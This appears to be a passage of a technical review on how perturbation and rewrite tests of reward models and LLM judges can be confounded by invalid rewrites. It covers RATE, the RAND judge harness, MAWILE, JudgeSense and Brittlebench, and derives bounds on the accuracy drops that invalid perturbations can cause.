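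The assumption about side effects fails if rewriting in one direction causes different errors from rewriting in the other. With the same made-up reward model, suppose a negative review with no typos scores 5, and its positive rewrite has no errors and scores 6. When asked for a negative version, this rewriter also tends to drop the sentence that describes the plot, which lowers the score by 1.5 points, so rewriting back gives 3.5. The double-rewrite estimate is then 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, although the true effect is still 1. The single-rewrite estimate, 6 − 5 = 1, is correct. In general, if $e_1$ and $e_0$ are the average effects on the score of the side changes in each direction, the double-rewrite estimate is off by $e_1 - e_0$.

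The paper's own samples include a similar case. One response listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do for a student. Asked to make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed this to "is unable to", and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o restored the positive sentiment, the score returned to 0.109. The single and double rewrites therefore give similar estimates of the effect of positive sentiment, 0.068 and 0.070. But the negative version probably also makes a false claim, and the positive version doesn't. Because the false claim appears and disappears with the negative sentiment, neither method can separate their effects on the score.

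A rewrite can also destroy information that a second rewrite can't restore. In one sample, the user asked for a numbered list of hit songs from the early 2000s, and the response named five. GPT-4o's less helpful version was "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make that helpful, it added a friendly phrase but no songs. The original scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 with a single rewrite but only 0.009 with the double rewrite, which compares two useless answers. GPT-4o couldn't have known which songs the original had named, or even that the user wanted a numbered list, since the researchers gave it only the text to rewrite. They acknowledge that leaving out the prompt could cause problems for complex attributes such as helpfulness.

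Some responses don't have the target attribute in any clear sense. GPT-4o reversed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then reversed it back, which changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to look for such cases and adjust their instructions, so RATE still needs a person to read the rewrites. That person also has to check that the rewriter followed the instructions, because language models with safety training tend not to make an answer less helpful when asked to.

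### Tests with a known answer

To check the method, the researchers needed a case where they knew the true effect. They used DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, as a stand-in for a reward model. Its score measures how positive a film review is, so the review's length should have almost no effect on the score.

They then assembled eleven sets of about 9,150 film reviews from IMDB. In one set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. The share of long reviews among the positive ones rose from set to set, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. In that last set, comparing long reviews with short ones meant comparing positive reviews with negative ones, and the simple comparison of averages showed a large effect of length. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero in all the sets.

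Another experiment used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer to estimate the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. The researchers selected responses so that helpfulness coincided more and more with complexity. The true effect is unknown, but it shouldn't depend on which responses they selected. The estimate from the simple comparison rose steadily as the two attributes became more closely linked. The estimates from the single and double rewrites stayed nearly constant, and the double-rewrite estimate varied less.

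These experiments are good evidence for rewriting over simple comparison, but weaker evidence that a second rewrite is needed. Each set contained equal numbers of responses with and without the target attribute, which hides much of the error that the second rewrite is meant to remove. If rewriting raises every score by $e$, the single-rewrite estimate is too high by $e$ for responses that lack the attribute and too low by $e$ for those that have it. With equal numbers, these errors cancel in the ATE. In the made-up example above, the two single-rewrite estimates of 3 and −1 average to 1, the right answer. If 80% of the reviews were negative, the average would be 2.2.

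### How far single and double rewrites differ

On ELI5, a collection of long answers to everyday questions, Reber and colleagues found that single and double rewrites gave very different estimates of how much ArmoRM rewards length, whether they estimated the ATE, the ATT or the ATU. They report similar discrepancies for other attributes and datasets.

The paper also prints randomly chosen responses with all three ArmoRM scores. Averaging the differences in four of these samples gives a rough idea of the gap's size, but eight or ten responses are far too few to estimate an effect.

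| Attribute | Dataset | Responses | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | ELI5 | 8 | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| More helpful | HelpSteer | 8 | 0.033 | 0.004 |
| More positive | HH-RLHF (assistant conversations) | 10 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Begins with a vowel | IMDB | 10 | −0.004 | 0.001 |

Rewriting twice removes most of the apparent effect of length. GPT-4o tidied up many of the informal answers, and the reward rose far more for a short answer that it both lengthened and tidied than for one that it only lengthened. The correction looks right here, and the vowel test supports it, since the double-rewrite estimate there is closer to zero.

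For helpfulness, the smaller figure is more doubtful. For the seven of eight responses that were originally helpful, the single rewrite gives an average effect of 0.038 and the double rewrite gives zero, which would mean that ArmoRM doesn't reward helpfulness at all. But the texts suggest that the zero may instead come from content lost in rewriting. One response described treatments for anxiety, and its unhelpful version read "There are pills and talking." When GPT-4o rewrote this version to be helpful, it asked for more details instead of giving a helpful answer, so the original content was lost, as with the list of songs. Before choosing between the two estimates, a researcher has to read the rewrites to see whether their side effects are the kind that cancel.

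The researchers also used RATE to compare three reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. A simple comparison of averages overstated how much one of them, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, favours long responses. NCSOFT, a Korean games company, built the second, OffsetBias, to correct several biases in FsfairX, including this one. RATE suggests that OffsetBias removed the preference for length but also began to penalise complexity. The third, ArmoRM, limited the preference for length without penalising complexity. The extra rewriting is cheap, as producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

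### Later uses and alternatives

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrite to study five features that reward models and LLM judges might favour too much: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result into a new plain version. When it added jargon, for example, a sentence on how exercise helps blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which response was better.

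This last step matters more for robustness testing than the double rewrite does. The researchers asked people to judge the exact texts that the models had scored, rather than assuming that the exaggerated version was equally good or worse, so an accidental change in quality affected both the human judgments and the model scores. Across models and features, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. For the reward models, the rate was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for list formatting, which people often preferred too.

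Bharadwaj and colleagues also report how often a model gave the exaggerated version the higher score. RATE's proof doesn't cover that figure, because side effects that cancel in an average score may not cancel in a count of which version scored higher. Suppose a feature always adds 0.1 points, while random differences in wording between the two rewrites add or subtract 1 point equally often. The average difference is 0.1, which is correct, but the version with the feature scores higher only half the time, when it should always do so.

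Other researchers try to prevent or filter out the side effects. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for training reward models, discards rewrites that share too few words with the original. In subjects such as maths and code, it also requires a rewrite to keep every number. If no rewrite passes, it leaves that training example's weight unchanged. These checks protect equations and constants, but a rewrite could still pass them after dropping the word "not".

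*RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a more targeted approach: the rewriter first receives the passage that shows the attribute, then makes a small edit there. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, rated each rewrite for 50 response pairs from 1 to 10 on whether it changed the target and little else. GPT-5-mini had also written the rewrites, so only GPT-4.1-mini's ratings came from a different model. Srivastava and colleagues, whose training method also relies on rewrites, consider perfect rewrites unattainable and accept approximations.

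### Neutral rewrites as controls

A tester can also measure the rewriter's side effects by asking for a rewrite that leaves the tested attribute unchanged. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recommend such a control in *Compared to What?* for experiments that alter one detail of a prompt. They tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The difference is about seven questions, too few to distinguish from chance, so the gender-swap result is not clear evidence of gender bias.

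The researchers' main method requires the paraphrase to change about as many words as the targeted edit, because larger edits tend to cause more changes. They ask for up to 50 paraphrases to find one whose share of altered tokens is within half a percentage point of the targeted edit's share. When they used this control to re-examine a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant. The same method still found a clear gender bias in a test of guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

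Neither group designed its method for the ranking accuracy of reward models, so applying it there is an inference. Suppose a tester has GPT-4o turn the bulleted lists in both responses of each pair into prose, and accuracy falls from 90% to 78%. GPT-4o also rewrites the same responses with the lists intact, and accuracy on these is 85%. The 12-point drop then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{90 - 85}_{\text{rewriting}} + \underbrace{85 - 78}_{\text{change of layout}} = 5 + 7.$$

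Only the 7 points are evidence that the reward model reacts to layout, and only if both kinds of rewrite have similar side effects. Without the control, the tester would attribute all 12 points to layout.

The control is less useful when the test is about paraphrasing itself, as in part of reWordBench, because a neutral rewrite is already a paraphrase. A tester could instead compare two independent paraphrases of each response. If the reward model ranks both paraphrased versions of a pair the same way but ranks the original pair differently, it is probably reacting to something the paraphrases share, such as GPT-4o's formal tone or a mistake GPT-4o made both times.

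A control such as RATE's second rewrite cannot make an invalid pair valid. Suppose the chosen response says "do not take this with alcohol" and the first rewrite drops the "not". The second rewrite is made from the first, so it will probably not restore the warning. The two rewrites may then get similar scores, in which case the error barely changes RATE's estimate of the average effect. In a ranking test, however, the error can still cause a false alarm, because a reward model that correctly scores the dangerous rewrite below the rejected response is counted as failing.

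Subtracting the accuracy on neutral rewrites would remove such false alarms from the total only if both kinds of rewrite spoiled about the same number of pairs. Turning a list into prose requires more changes than light rewording, so it probably spoils more pairs. Someone still has to compare the rewritten responses with their prompts to find out how many.

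## Audits of LLM judges in 2026: how perturbations are screened

In some 2026 audits of LLM judges, a model, a person or both check each altered text before the judge grades it. These judges work from a rubric, a written list of what to reward and what to penalise. An edit that is harmless under one rubric can be damaging under another, so a checker who looks only at the original and altered texts may approve an invalid perturbation.

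### A writer, a validator and a human reviewer

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library from RAND, an American research organisation, that generates tests for LLM judges. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini alters the responses, Google's Gemini 3 Pro checks that each altered response has the label the test needs, and a person can then accept, edit or reject it. A judge's score is the share of its grades that match the target label.

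Paraphrasing a response or changing its length or layout should not change the grade, but other edits should. In a label flip, for example, GPT-4o mini rewrites a response so that it clearly violates the rubric.

The researchers tested four judges on four benchmarks. FORTRESS and HarmBench concern dangerous requests, and the judges mostly give yes-or-no verdicts on the responses. PERSUADE contains argumentative essays by school students, which the judges grade from 1 to 6. AgentHarm contains transcripts in which a language model works through a harmful task in several steps. To limit costs, the researchers used ten samples from each of the first three benchmarks and sixteen from AgentHarm.

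On the first three benchmarks, the human reviewers changed nothing because the perturbations "appeared to satisfy the intended reliability tests". They had about ten texts to review per kind of edit on each benchmark, and ten clean samples are weak evidence that bad ones are rare. Dev and colleagues don't explain what counted as satisfying a test.

The agent transcripts needed far more work. Reviewers edited 14 of the 16 transcripts that models had altered to break the rubric, but only 2 of the 16 altered to satisfy it. The researchers attribute this mainly to the safety training of the model that made the alterations. A correction doesn't always mean that the label was wrong, because reviewers also wanted the transcripts to be realistic. But if a model is told to make an agent commit fraud and writes a version too mild to break any rule, a judge would be right to pass it, and a test without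 review would wrongly count that as a missed violation.

Safety training may also have weakened the automatic check. When Gemini 3 Pro returned a safety error instead of a verdict, GPT-4o mini checked its own work, as GPT-4o did for PRM-BiasBench. This presumably happened most often with the most dangerous responses, where an independent check matters most. The researchers don't report how often it happened.

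### When the rubric grades the writing itself

Dev and colleagues expect a paraphrase to get the same grade as the original because it has the same meaning and facts. That makes sense for HarmBench, since instructions for making a weapon are harmful in any wording, but less so for PERSUADE, where the judge assesses the quality of the writing. The argument that follows is an analysis of the test's design, not a finding from the paper.

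Suppose a twelve-year-old writes, "Phones is bad in class because kids dont listen and than there grades goes down." A paraphrase might read, "Phones are harmful in class because students stop listening and their grades fall." The paraphrase makes the same claim for the same reason, but without the errors. If the rubric rewards command of language, the paraphrase deserves a higher grade, and a judge that gives both versions the same grade is wrong. A paraphrase can also deserve a lower grade than the original if it makes a gifted student's lively prose bland.

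The paper doesn't include the essay rubric, but it describes PERSUADE as assessing several dimensions of writing quality, and language is probably one of them. If essays were scored only on whether the student took a position and supported it, the same paraphrase would be a fair test.

This makes the lowest paraphrase score, 40%, hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to Gemini 2.5 Pro on PERSUADE, but their table gives a minimum of 50% for PERSUADE and 40% for FORTRESS. If the score is from PERSUADE, some of the grades counted as wrong may be correct, because paraphrasing may have made the essays better or worse. If it is from FORTRESS, GPT-4o mini may have softened a dangerous answer while paraphrasing it, which could change the correct verdict.

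Ordinary grading errors also confound the results, because the harness compares each grade with the target rather than with the judge's own grade for the original. Suppose the target is 4. A judge that gives both the original and the paraphrase a 3 fails the test despite being consistent, and a judge that gives the original a 3 and the paraphrase a 4 passes. The harness also has the judges grade unmodified copies, which gives a rough idea of how common these errors are. The table shows the share of grades that matched the target, averaged across the four judges.

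| Test | PERSUADE | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copies | 37.5% | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Layout changes (range of three tests) | 35.0% to 52.5% | 72.5% to 82.5% | 50.0% to 61.7% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | 72.5% | not reported |

On the essays, the judges matched the target more often after paraphrasing than before. A paraphrase score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that paraphrasing caused the other 40% of grades to miss it. Perhaps the judges marked the original essays too harshly, and the better prose in the paraphrases raised their grades to the target. Chance may also explain some of the increase, since the paraphrase figure comes from only 40 grades.

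The errors are large enough to suggest that something else went wrong too. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.4 points on unmodified essays and 1.2 points on paraphrases. It matched the target on at least five of the ten paraphrases, so it missed the others by an average of at least 2.4 points on a six-grade scale. Better grammar would hardly justify such a change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same average error on the paraphrases. If both judges gave similar unexpected grades to the same few essays, the paraphrases would be the most likely cause, but if they disagreed, the judges would be more suspect. Someone could check this by reading at most five essays per judge.

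The layout tests change blank lines, spaces within lines, or indentation. For FORTRESS and HarmBench, these edits don't change the correct judgment, because spacing doesn't make an answer more or less harmful. In an essay, removing blank lines can run paragraphs together, which might matter under a rubric that rewards organisation. A language model asked to change the spacing may also correct a student's spelling. In RATE, GPT-4o removed HTML tags when asked only to shorten reviews. A program can detect such extra changes by deleting all spaces and line breaks from both versions and comparing what remains.

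Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes reduce reliability more than changes of wording do. Only the HarmBench results support this when the unmodified copies are the baseline. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the score by about 26 points and the layout changes by at most 11. On PERSUADE, the score was higher in two of the three layout tests than on the unmodified copies.

### Stating the expected effect before the test

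Hassell and colleagues address the dependence on rubrics with MAWILE, their auditing tool. Each perturbation in it is declared either "invariant", meaning it should not change the judge's verdict, or "directional", meaning it should make the verdict worse. One directional edit adds to the user's request a requirement that the existing response doesn't meet. A separate validation model checks the rewritten texts against these declarations, and only those that pass go to the judge.

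The tester can choose different models as writer, validator and judge. Unlike the rewriters in reWordBench and RATE, the writer receives the user's request along with the response it alters, so it may detect that the user wanted a rhyme or a numbered list.

Hassell and colleagues don't use directional edits when a judge compares two responses, because damaging the better response may narrow the quality gap without changing which one should win.

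In the worked audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 250 conversations from MT-Bench from 1 to 10, and Kimi K3 wrote the perturbations. A planning model read the rubric and some sample items, then proposed nine invariant and five directional edits. It left out length changes because the rubric rewards depth, even though MAWILE's general catalogue lists them as invariant.

One answer to the question "Why does bread rise?" is "Yeast feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide, which the stretchy dough traps as bubbles." A shorter version is "Yeast makes gas, and the dough traps it." Both are correct, so they should get the same score under a rubric that covers only correctness, but the first should score higher under a rubric that rewards depth. If the audit had included this edit and treated it as invariant, it would have counted a correct difference in scores under the second rubric as a bias towards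 long answers.

The RAND harness ran length tests on PERSUADE. Dev and colleagues describe the longer version as having "additional explanation", and an argumentative essay that explains more could deserve a better grade. The planner's decision in MAWILE doesn't automatically apply to another rubric, so a tester who changes the rubric has to review the list of edits again.

The effect of a directional edit also depends on the rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected none of the format violations that the audit introduced. This may be a serious blind spot, or the rubric may give no credit for format, in which case a broken format needn't lower the score. The strength of the damage also varies with the model that writes the edits. When Hassell and colleagues repeated their experiments with Qwen3.8-Max in place of Kimi K3, judges' detection rate for damaged items changed by 7.5 percentage points on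 average. Some of the apparent misses may therefore come from edits that did little harm.

The flip rate for invariant edits differed by only 0.5 points between the two writer models. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the rewrites were valid, because both models could make similar mistakes. A program also makes some of the edits, such as swapping the order of two responses, so these are the same whichever model writes the rest. The researchers acknowledge that validators may introduce their own errors, but they don't report how many rewrites the validator rejected or any human check of its decisions.

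### Separating the judge's noise from the edit

An LLM judge can change its verdict when rerun on the same input, and a noise baseline measures how often this happens. The worked audit counted a flip only when a score moved by more than one point. Verdicts flipped on 4.0% of unmodified items and on 15.9% of items after a program reordered the rubric's criteria, the highest rate for any invariant edit. One item's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

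Bad rewriting can't explain the difference of 11.9 points, because a program moved the criteria without rewording them and the response didn't change. If the response had been paraphrased, subtracting the baseline would still remove the judge's random changes, but it wouldn't remove the verdicts that changed because the paraphrase was worse.

A judge with little noise can still be sensitive to edits. On Search Arena, where judges compare two answers to a query that requires web search, Gemma 3 4B flipped 0.4% of its verdicts on reruns and 13.8% after Kimi K3's invariant edits.

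A judge with a lot of noise creates a less obvious problem. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two wordings of the instruction to the judge. They also repeated each wording to see how often a judge agreed with itself. Their main measure is

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \text{JSS}_{\text{rep}},$$

where JSS, the Judge Sensitivity Score, is the share of items that get the same verdict twice. The first term compares the two wordings and the second compares identical runs. A more negative result means that the change of wording costs more agreement. Two of the judges that rated summaries for coherence on a five-point scale show how misleading the difference can be.

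| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Agreement on identical prompts | ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3-8b | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |
| deepseek-v4-flash-ds | 0.628 | 0.630 | −0.002 |

The second judge appears almost unaffected by wording, but it disagreed with itself on 37% of identical prompts. It had little agreement left to lose. Suppose a judge gives label $k$ with probability $p_k$ under one wording and $q_k$ under the other. For that item, the expected difference is

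$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2.$$

If the judge always answers 4 under the first wording and always 3 under the second, the result is −1. If it answers 4 on 70% of runs and 3 on the rest under the first wording, and the second wording reverses those shares, the result is −0.16. The most common verdict changes from 4 to 3 in both cases, but the noisy judge's measured sensitivity is less than a sixth as large.

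Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report but don't interpret results for judges with less than 90% self-agreement on a task. They also ran one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, both directly and inside agent software that doesn't let the user control randomness. On coherence, the judge's agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560 inside the software, but its corrected score, ΔJSS, moved closer to zero, from −0.206 to −0.124, wrongly suggesting that the judge had become more consistent.

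An ordinary reward model gives practically the same score every time it scores the same response, so noise baselines matter mainly for LLM judges. Checking that the altered text is valid matters equally for both.

### Five failures in 2,400 questions

Models that check perturbations also need to be checked, and the most detailed evidence from such checks concerns prompts. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in standard benchmarks to see whether language models would still answer them correctly. They counted an edit as valid if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to find it.

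Prompts are easier to check than responses. "Waht is the captial of Chile?" has the same answer as the correctly spelled question, so a checker can ignore the typos. But a response full of typos is worse than a clean one, even if all its facts are still correct. A model's success at checking prompts therefore probably overstates how well it would check responses.

The researchers focused on the four edits most likely to change a question's meaning: typos, merged words, split words, and deleted common words such as "of" and "to". They had GPT-5 check 100 questions for each edit on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, 2,400 in all. It found five failures, or 0.2%. In some of these, the edit had broken up or altered a phrase such as "greater than". In others, it had deleted a word that linked two quantities.

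Three experts also labelled 35 questions for each combination, 840 in all, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94.0% of cases. This agreement rate alone doesn't show that GPT-5 can identify questions that should be rejected, because a checker that approved everything would also have matched the experts 94% of the time if they rejected 6% of the questions.

GPT-5 may have approved nearly all the questions that people rejected. If it rejected the same share of the 840 questions as of the 2,400, it rejected about two. The 6% disagreement amounts to about 50 questions, so people would have to have rejected nearly all of those while GPT-5 approved them. People would then have rejected about 6% of the 840, nearly thirty times GPT-5's rate.

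This calculation depends on an assumption about GPT-5, because Romanou and colleagues don't report how many questions the experts rejected. The experts' rate of agreement with one another, 89.2%, supports the same conclusion without that assumption, because two experts can disagree about a question only if one of them rejects it. Even if all three agreed on 89.2% of the questions and only one expert rejected each of the others, each expert must have rejected 3.6% of the questions on average. The claim that 99.8% of the perturbations kept all crucial information therefore looks too optimistic.

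The six benchmarks also don't cover every task the researchers used these edits on. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, splitting words led models to write code containing "numbe r", which can't run. A split word does little harm in a geography question, but HumanEval's prompts contain the beginning of the program, and if the edit split words there, even a correct continuation might fail. Romanou and colleagues attribute the near-total collapse in performance to brittleness in the models. Checking the altered prompts for broken code would show how much of the collapse the models could have avoided.

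### Agreement statistics when failures are rare

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects it for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and works with any number of raters. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

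Take 1,000 perturbations, of which people reject 10, and compare three imaginary checkers.

| Checker's rejections | Rejections that people share | Invalid items approved | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 99% | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 0.66 |

The first and third checkers have the same raw agreement, even though the first is useless and the third catches every invalid item. Kappa distinguishes them, but it is unstable when failures are so rare. If the second checker caught seven of the ten invalid items instead of five, while still rejecting ten in total, its kappa would rise from 0.49 to 0.70. A tester who wants to know how many bad perturbations slip through needs a simpler figure, the share of human-rejected items that the checker also rejected, but Romanou and colleagues don't report it.

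The reported agreement among the experts is a kappa of 0.714 and an alpha of 0.833, which is hard to reconcile with rare failures. If two raters each reject a share $p$ of the items, their chance agreement is $1 - 2p(1-p)$. With a raw agreement of 0.892, a kappa of 0.714 then implies that each rejected about 25%. That can't be right if GPT-5 rejected almost nothing and still matched people 94% of the time. Either GPT-5 rejected far more of these 840 questions, or the kappa covers more than the yes-or-no decision. For example, it may include the experts' classification of error types.

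Paraphrases went through a different check. GPT-4o both wrote and rated them, and three experts also rated them, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5. To make sure the experts used the whole scale, the researchers included some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample.

GPT-4o's rating matched the rounded human average in 83.3% of cases. The quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size, was 0.678. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only how two raters order the items, was lower at 0.447.

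Weighted kappa and Spearman's correlation can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A person and a model both give five planted paraphrases a 1. For each of 100 ordinary paraphrases, each rater flips a coin to choose between 4 and 5, and they agree on half. The weighted kappa is 0.70, although the model's ratings don't predict which ordinary paraphrases the person preferred. Kappa is high because it penalises large errors most, and the model avoids them by recognising the planted paraphrases. Spearman's correlation is only 0.17, because most of the ordering concerns the ordinary paraphrases.

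GPT-4o's 0.447 is better than that, so its ratings probably carried some information about the ordinary paraphrases. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the published statistics include the planted items. If they do, the 0.678 may come largely from recognising obvious failures. A more demanding test would plant fluent paraphrases with one serious error, such as a missing "not", and count how many the checker caught.

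A paraphrase can also make a task easier. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing did little harm and sometimes improved accuracy, and they suggest that GPT-4o may have put the questions into more standard language. An unchanged score could therefore mean that the new wording hurt the model's performance but the clearer question made up for it.

### Do two instructions ask for the same judgment?

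Rewording a judge's instructions leaves the response and its quality unchanged, but the new instructions may call for a different judgment. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used Claude 3 Opus to write four variants of each judging prompt. One original prompt asks, "Is the response understandable?" A variant asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A judge could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second for a dense legal explanation that takes effort to understand.

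Three language models checked the variants and gave the pairs of prompts average similarity scores of 79% to 84%. Three people rated whether each pair required the same evaluation task, which is a better question than whether the prompts look alike. Their average rating was 76 out of 100, or about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Kappa was 0.78 and alpha was 0.81.

The high kappa shows that the raters agreed with one another, but not that the prompts were equivalent, since raters who all thought that two prompts set different tasks would also agree. A high kappa also requires some variation between pairs, so the raters probably agreed that some pairs were less equivalent than others. Subasic and colleagues describe the equivalence of their variants as guaranteed by construction, but an average of 76 doesn't support that claim.

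The paper's best evidence that the prompt variants set the same task comes from human ratings. Ten annotators rated 650 items using the same variants as instructions, with at least three people rating each item. Their agreement was between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the statistic. For LLM judges, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, averaged 0.40 across the different wordings and 0.89 with a fixed prompt. The human figures were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the exact size of the gap between people and LLM judges is uncertain. Still, if the variants had set different tasks, people's ratings should have diverged too.

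Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark after reviewers found serious faults. One instruction asked whether a statement was correct, while another asked whether it contained errors. A judge that understood both would answer yes to one and no to the other, and the benchmark recorded this as inconsistency. The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which led the researchers to suspect the instruction. Testers of reward models can look for a similar pattern, since a perturbation that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount may have damaged the response pairs.

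The correct answer also came first in every comparison in that version, so a judge that always chose the first response looked perfectly accurate and stable. In the rebuilt benchmark, the judges see each comparison in both orders, so this strategy is right exactly half the time.

For the new version, a program checks that both instructions in a pair call for the same set of answers, with yes and no meaning the same things. It can't check whether they call for the same judgment. A model-based check approved every pair, but the researchers disregarded the result because the checkers had consulted the program that generated the prompts and its equivalence tests, instead of judging the prompts as written. No person or independent model has scored the pairs in this release.

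However, the 880 items are built from only 40 pairs of instructions, and the researchers print all the templates, so a reader could check them in an afternoon. A benchmark that paraphrases responses can't be checked this way, because each response needs its own rewrite, and approving one rewrite reveals little about whether the next is acceptable.

The rebuilding also introduced new faults. Annotators tended to prefer longer responses, so the researchers removed items until the longer response won exactly half the time. In one build, this left the annotators unanimous on 54% of the items in one group and 16% in the other. A judge that handled close calls well would have looked biased about length. In another build, the choice of instruction pair revealed the correct answer.

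The researchers found these faults by testing how well a simple rule could do without understanding the task. On the released comparisons, always choosing the longer response is right 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The same check would have exposed the fault in RewardBench's maths pairs, where choosing the response with a boxed answer is right every time.

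## How much of an accuracy drop invalid perturbations can explain

Most of the tests described so far lack a reliable estimate of how many perturbations were invalid. We can still calculate how large an accuracy drop a given share of invalid perturbations could cause, and how many examples someone would have to read to rule that share out. If one perturbation in ten reverses which response is better, a reward model with no fault can appear to lose eight or nine points of accuracy.

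### The drop a robust model would show

Suppose a reward model ranks a share $a$ of the original pairs correctly and judges the perturbed responses just as well. Suppose also that a share $v$ of the perturbations is invalid, but the tester keeps the original labels.

If an invalid perturbation makes the rejected response the better one, the model ranks that response first with probability $a$. It therefore agrees with the old label only with probability $1-a$, and its measured accuracy is

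$$(1-v)\,a + v\,(1-a) = a - v\,(2a-1).$$

If the perturbation makes the two responses equally good, the model can only pick one at random, and its measured accuracy is

$$(1-v)\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}v = a - v\,(a-0.5).$$

The false drop is therefore $v(2a-1)$ for reversals and $v(a-0.5)$ for ties, so a tie adds half as much to it as a reversal. With an accuracy $a$ of 93% and a share $v$ of 10% invalid perturbations, the false drop is 8.6 points if they are all reversals and 4.3 if they are all ties. The table gives the false drop in points, from all ties to all reversals.

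| Invalid share | Model with 75% accuracy | Model with 93% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| 5% | 1.3 to 2.5 | 2.2 to 4.3 |
| 10% | 2.5 to 5.0 | 4.3 to 8.6 |
| 20% | 5.0 to 10.0 | 8.6 to 17.2 |

Invalid perturbations reduce measured accuracy more for more accurate models. If 10% of the perturbations reverse which response is better, a model with 95% accuracy falls to 86% and one with 75% falls to 70%. The more accurate model then looks more fragile because it drops 9 points instead of 5, even though the invalid perturbations cause both drops.

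The formulas assume that the model's scores reflect the change in quality. If a model's preferences stay the same when a perturbation lowers a response's quality, its accuracy doesn't drop, so a test with many invalid perturbations favours models that are less sensitive to quality.

In Wu and colleagues' paraphrase test, the standard model's accuracy on Chat fell 5.0 points from 93.6%. If 10% of the paraphrases were invalid, they could lower even a faultless model's accuracy by 4.4 to 8.7 points, which could explain the whole drop. The regularised model lost only 1.4 points on Chat. If its scores tracked quality, a drop that small would mean that at most about 3.5% of the paraphrases were invalid. But it was trained to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, so it may not have scored invalid paraphrases lower.

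### Bounds when only the invalid share is known

A real model may be fragile as well, and nobody knows how it treats the invalid pairs. The accuracy on valid pairs still has limits. Let $A'$ be the measured accuracy after perturbation, and let $A'_I$ be the share of invalid pairs on which the model agrees with the old label. The accuracy on valid pairs is then

$$A'_V = \frac{A' - v\,A'_I}{1-v}.$$

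Since $A'_I$ must lie between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{A'-v}{1-v} \;\le\; A'_V \;\le\; \frac{A'}{1-v}.$$

Across all the transformations of Chat, the standard model's accuracy in reWordBench fell from 93.6% to 78.3%, a drop of 15.3 points. If a hypothetical 10% of the perturbations were invalid, accuracy on the valid pairs would be between 75.9% and 87.0%. If the model's original accuracy on those pairs was also 93.6%, its drop on them would be between 6.6 and 17.7 points.

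Extra assumptions narrow the range. If the model judged the invalid pairs as accurately as it had judged the originals, the drop on valid pairs is 7.3 points when every invalid perturbation is a reversal and 12.2 when every one is a tie. In both cases, invalid perturbations don't explain the whole drop. The lower bound would reach zero only if at least 16.3% of the perturbations were invalid.

The assumption about original accuracy is doubtful, because the pairs that perturbation most easily invalidates are those of nearly equal quality, which a reward model is also most likely to get wrong. Its original accuracy on the pairs that stayed valid was therefore probably above 93.6%. Without any assumption about this accuracy, the bounds on the drop widen to between 5.9 and 24.1 points. The tester can avoid the problem by measuring accuracy before and after perturbation on the same valid pairs,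 but that requires knowing which pairs are valid.

### The same arithmetic for questions and average scores

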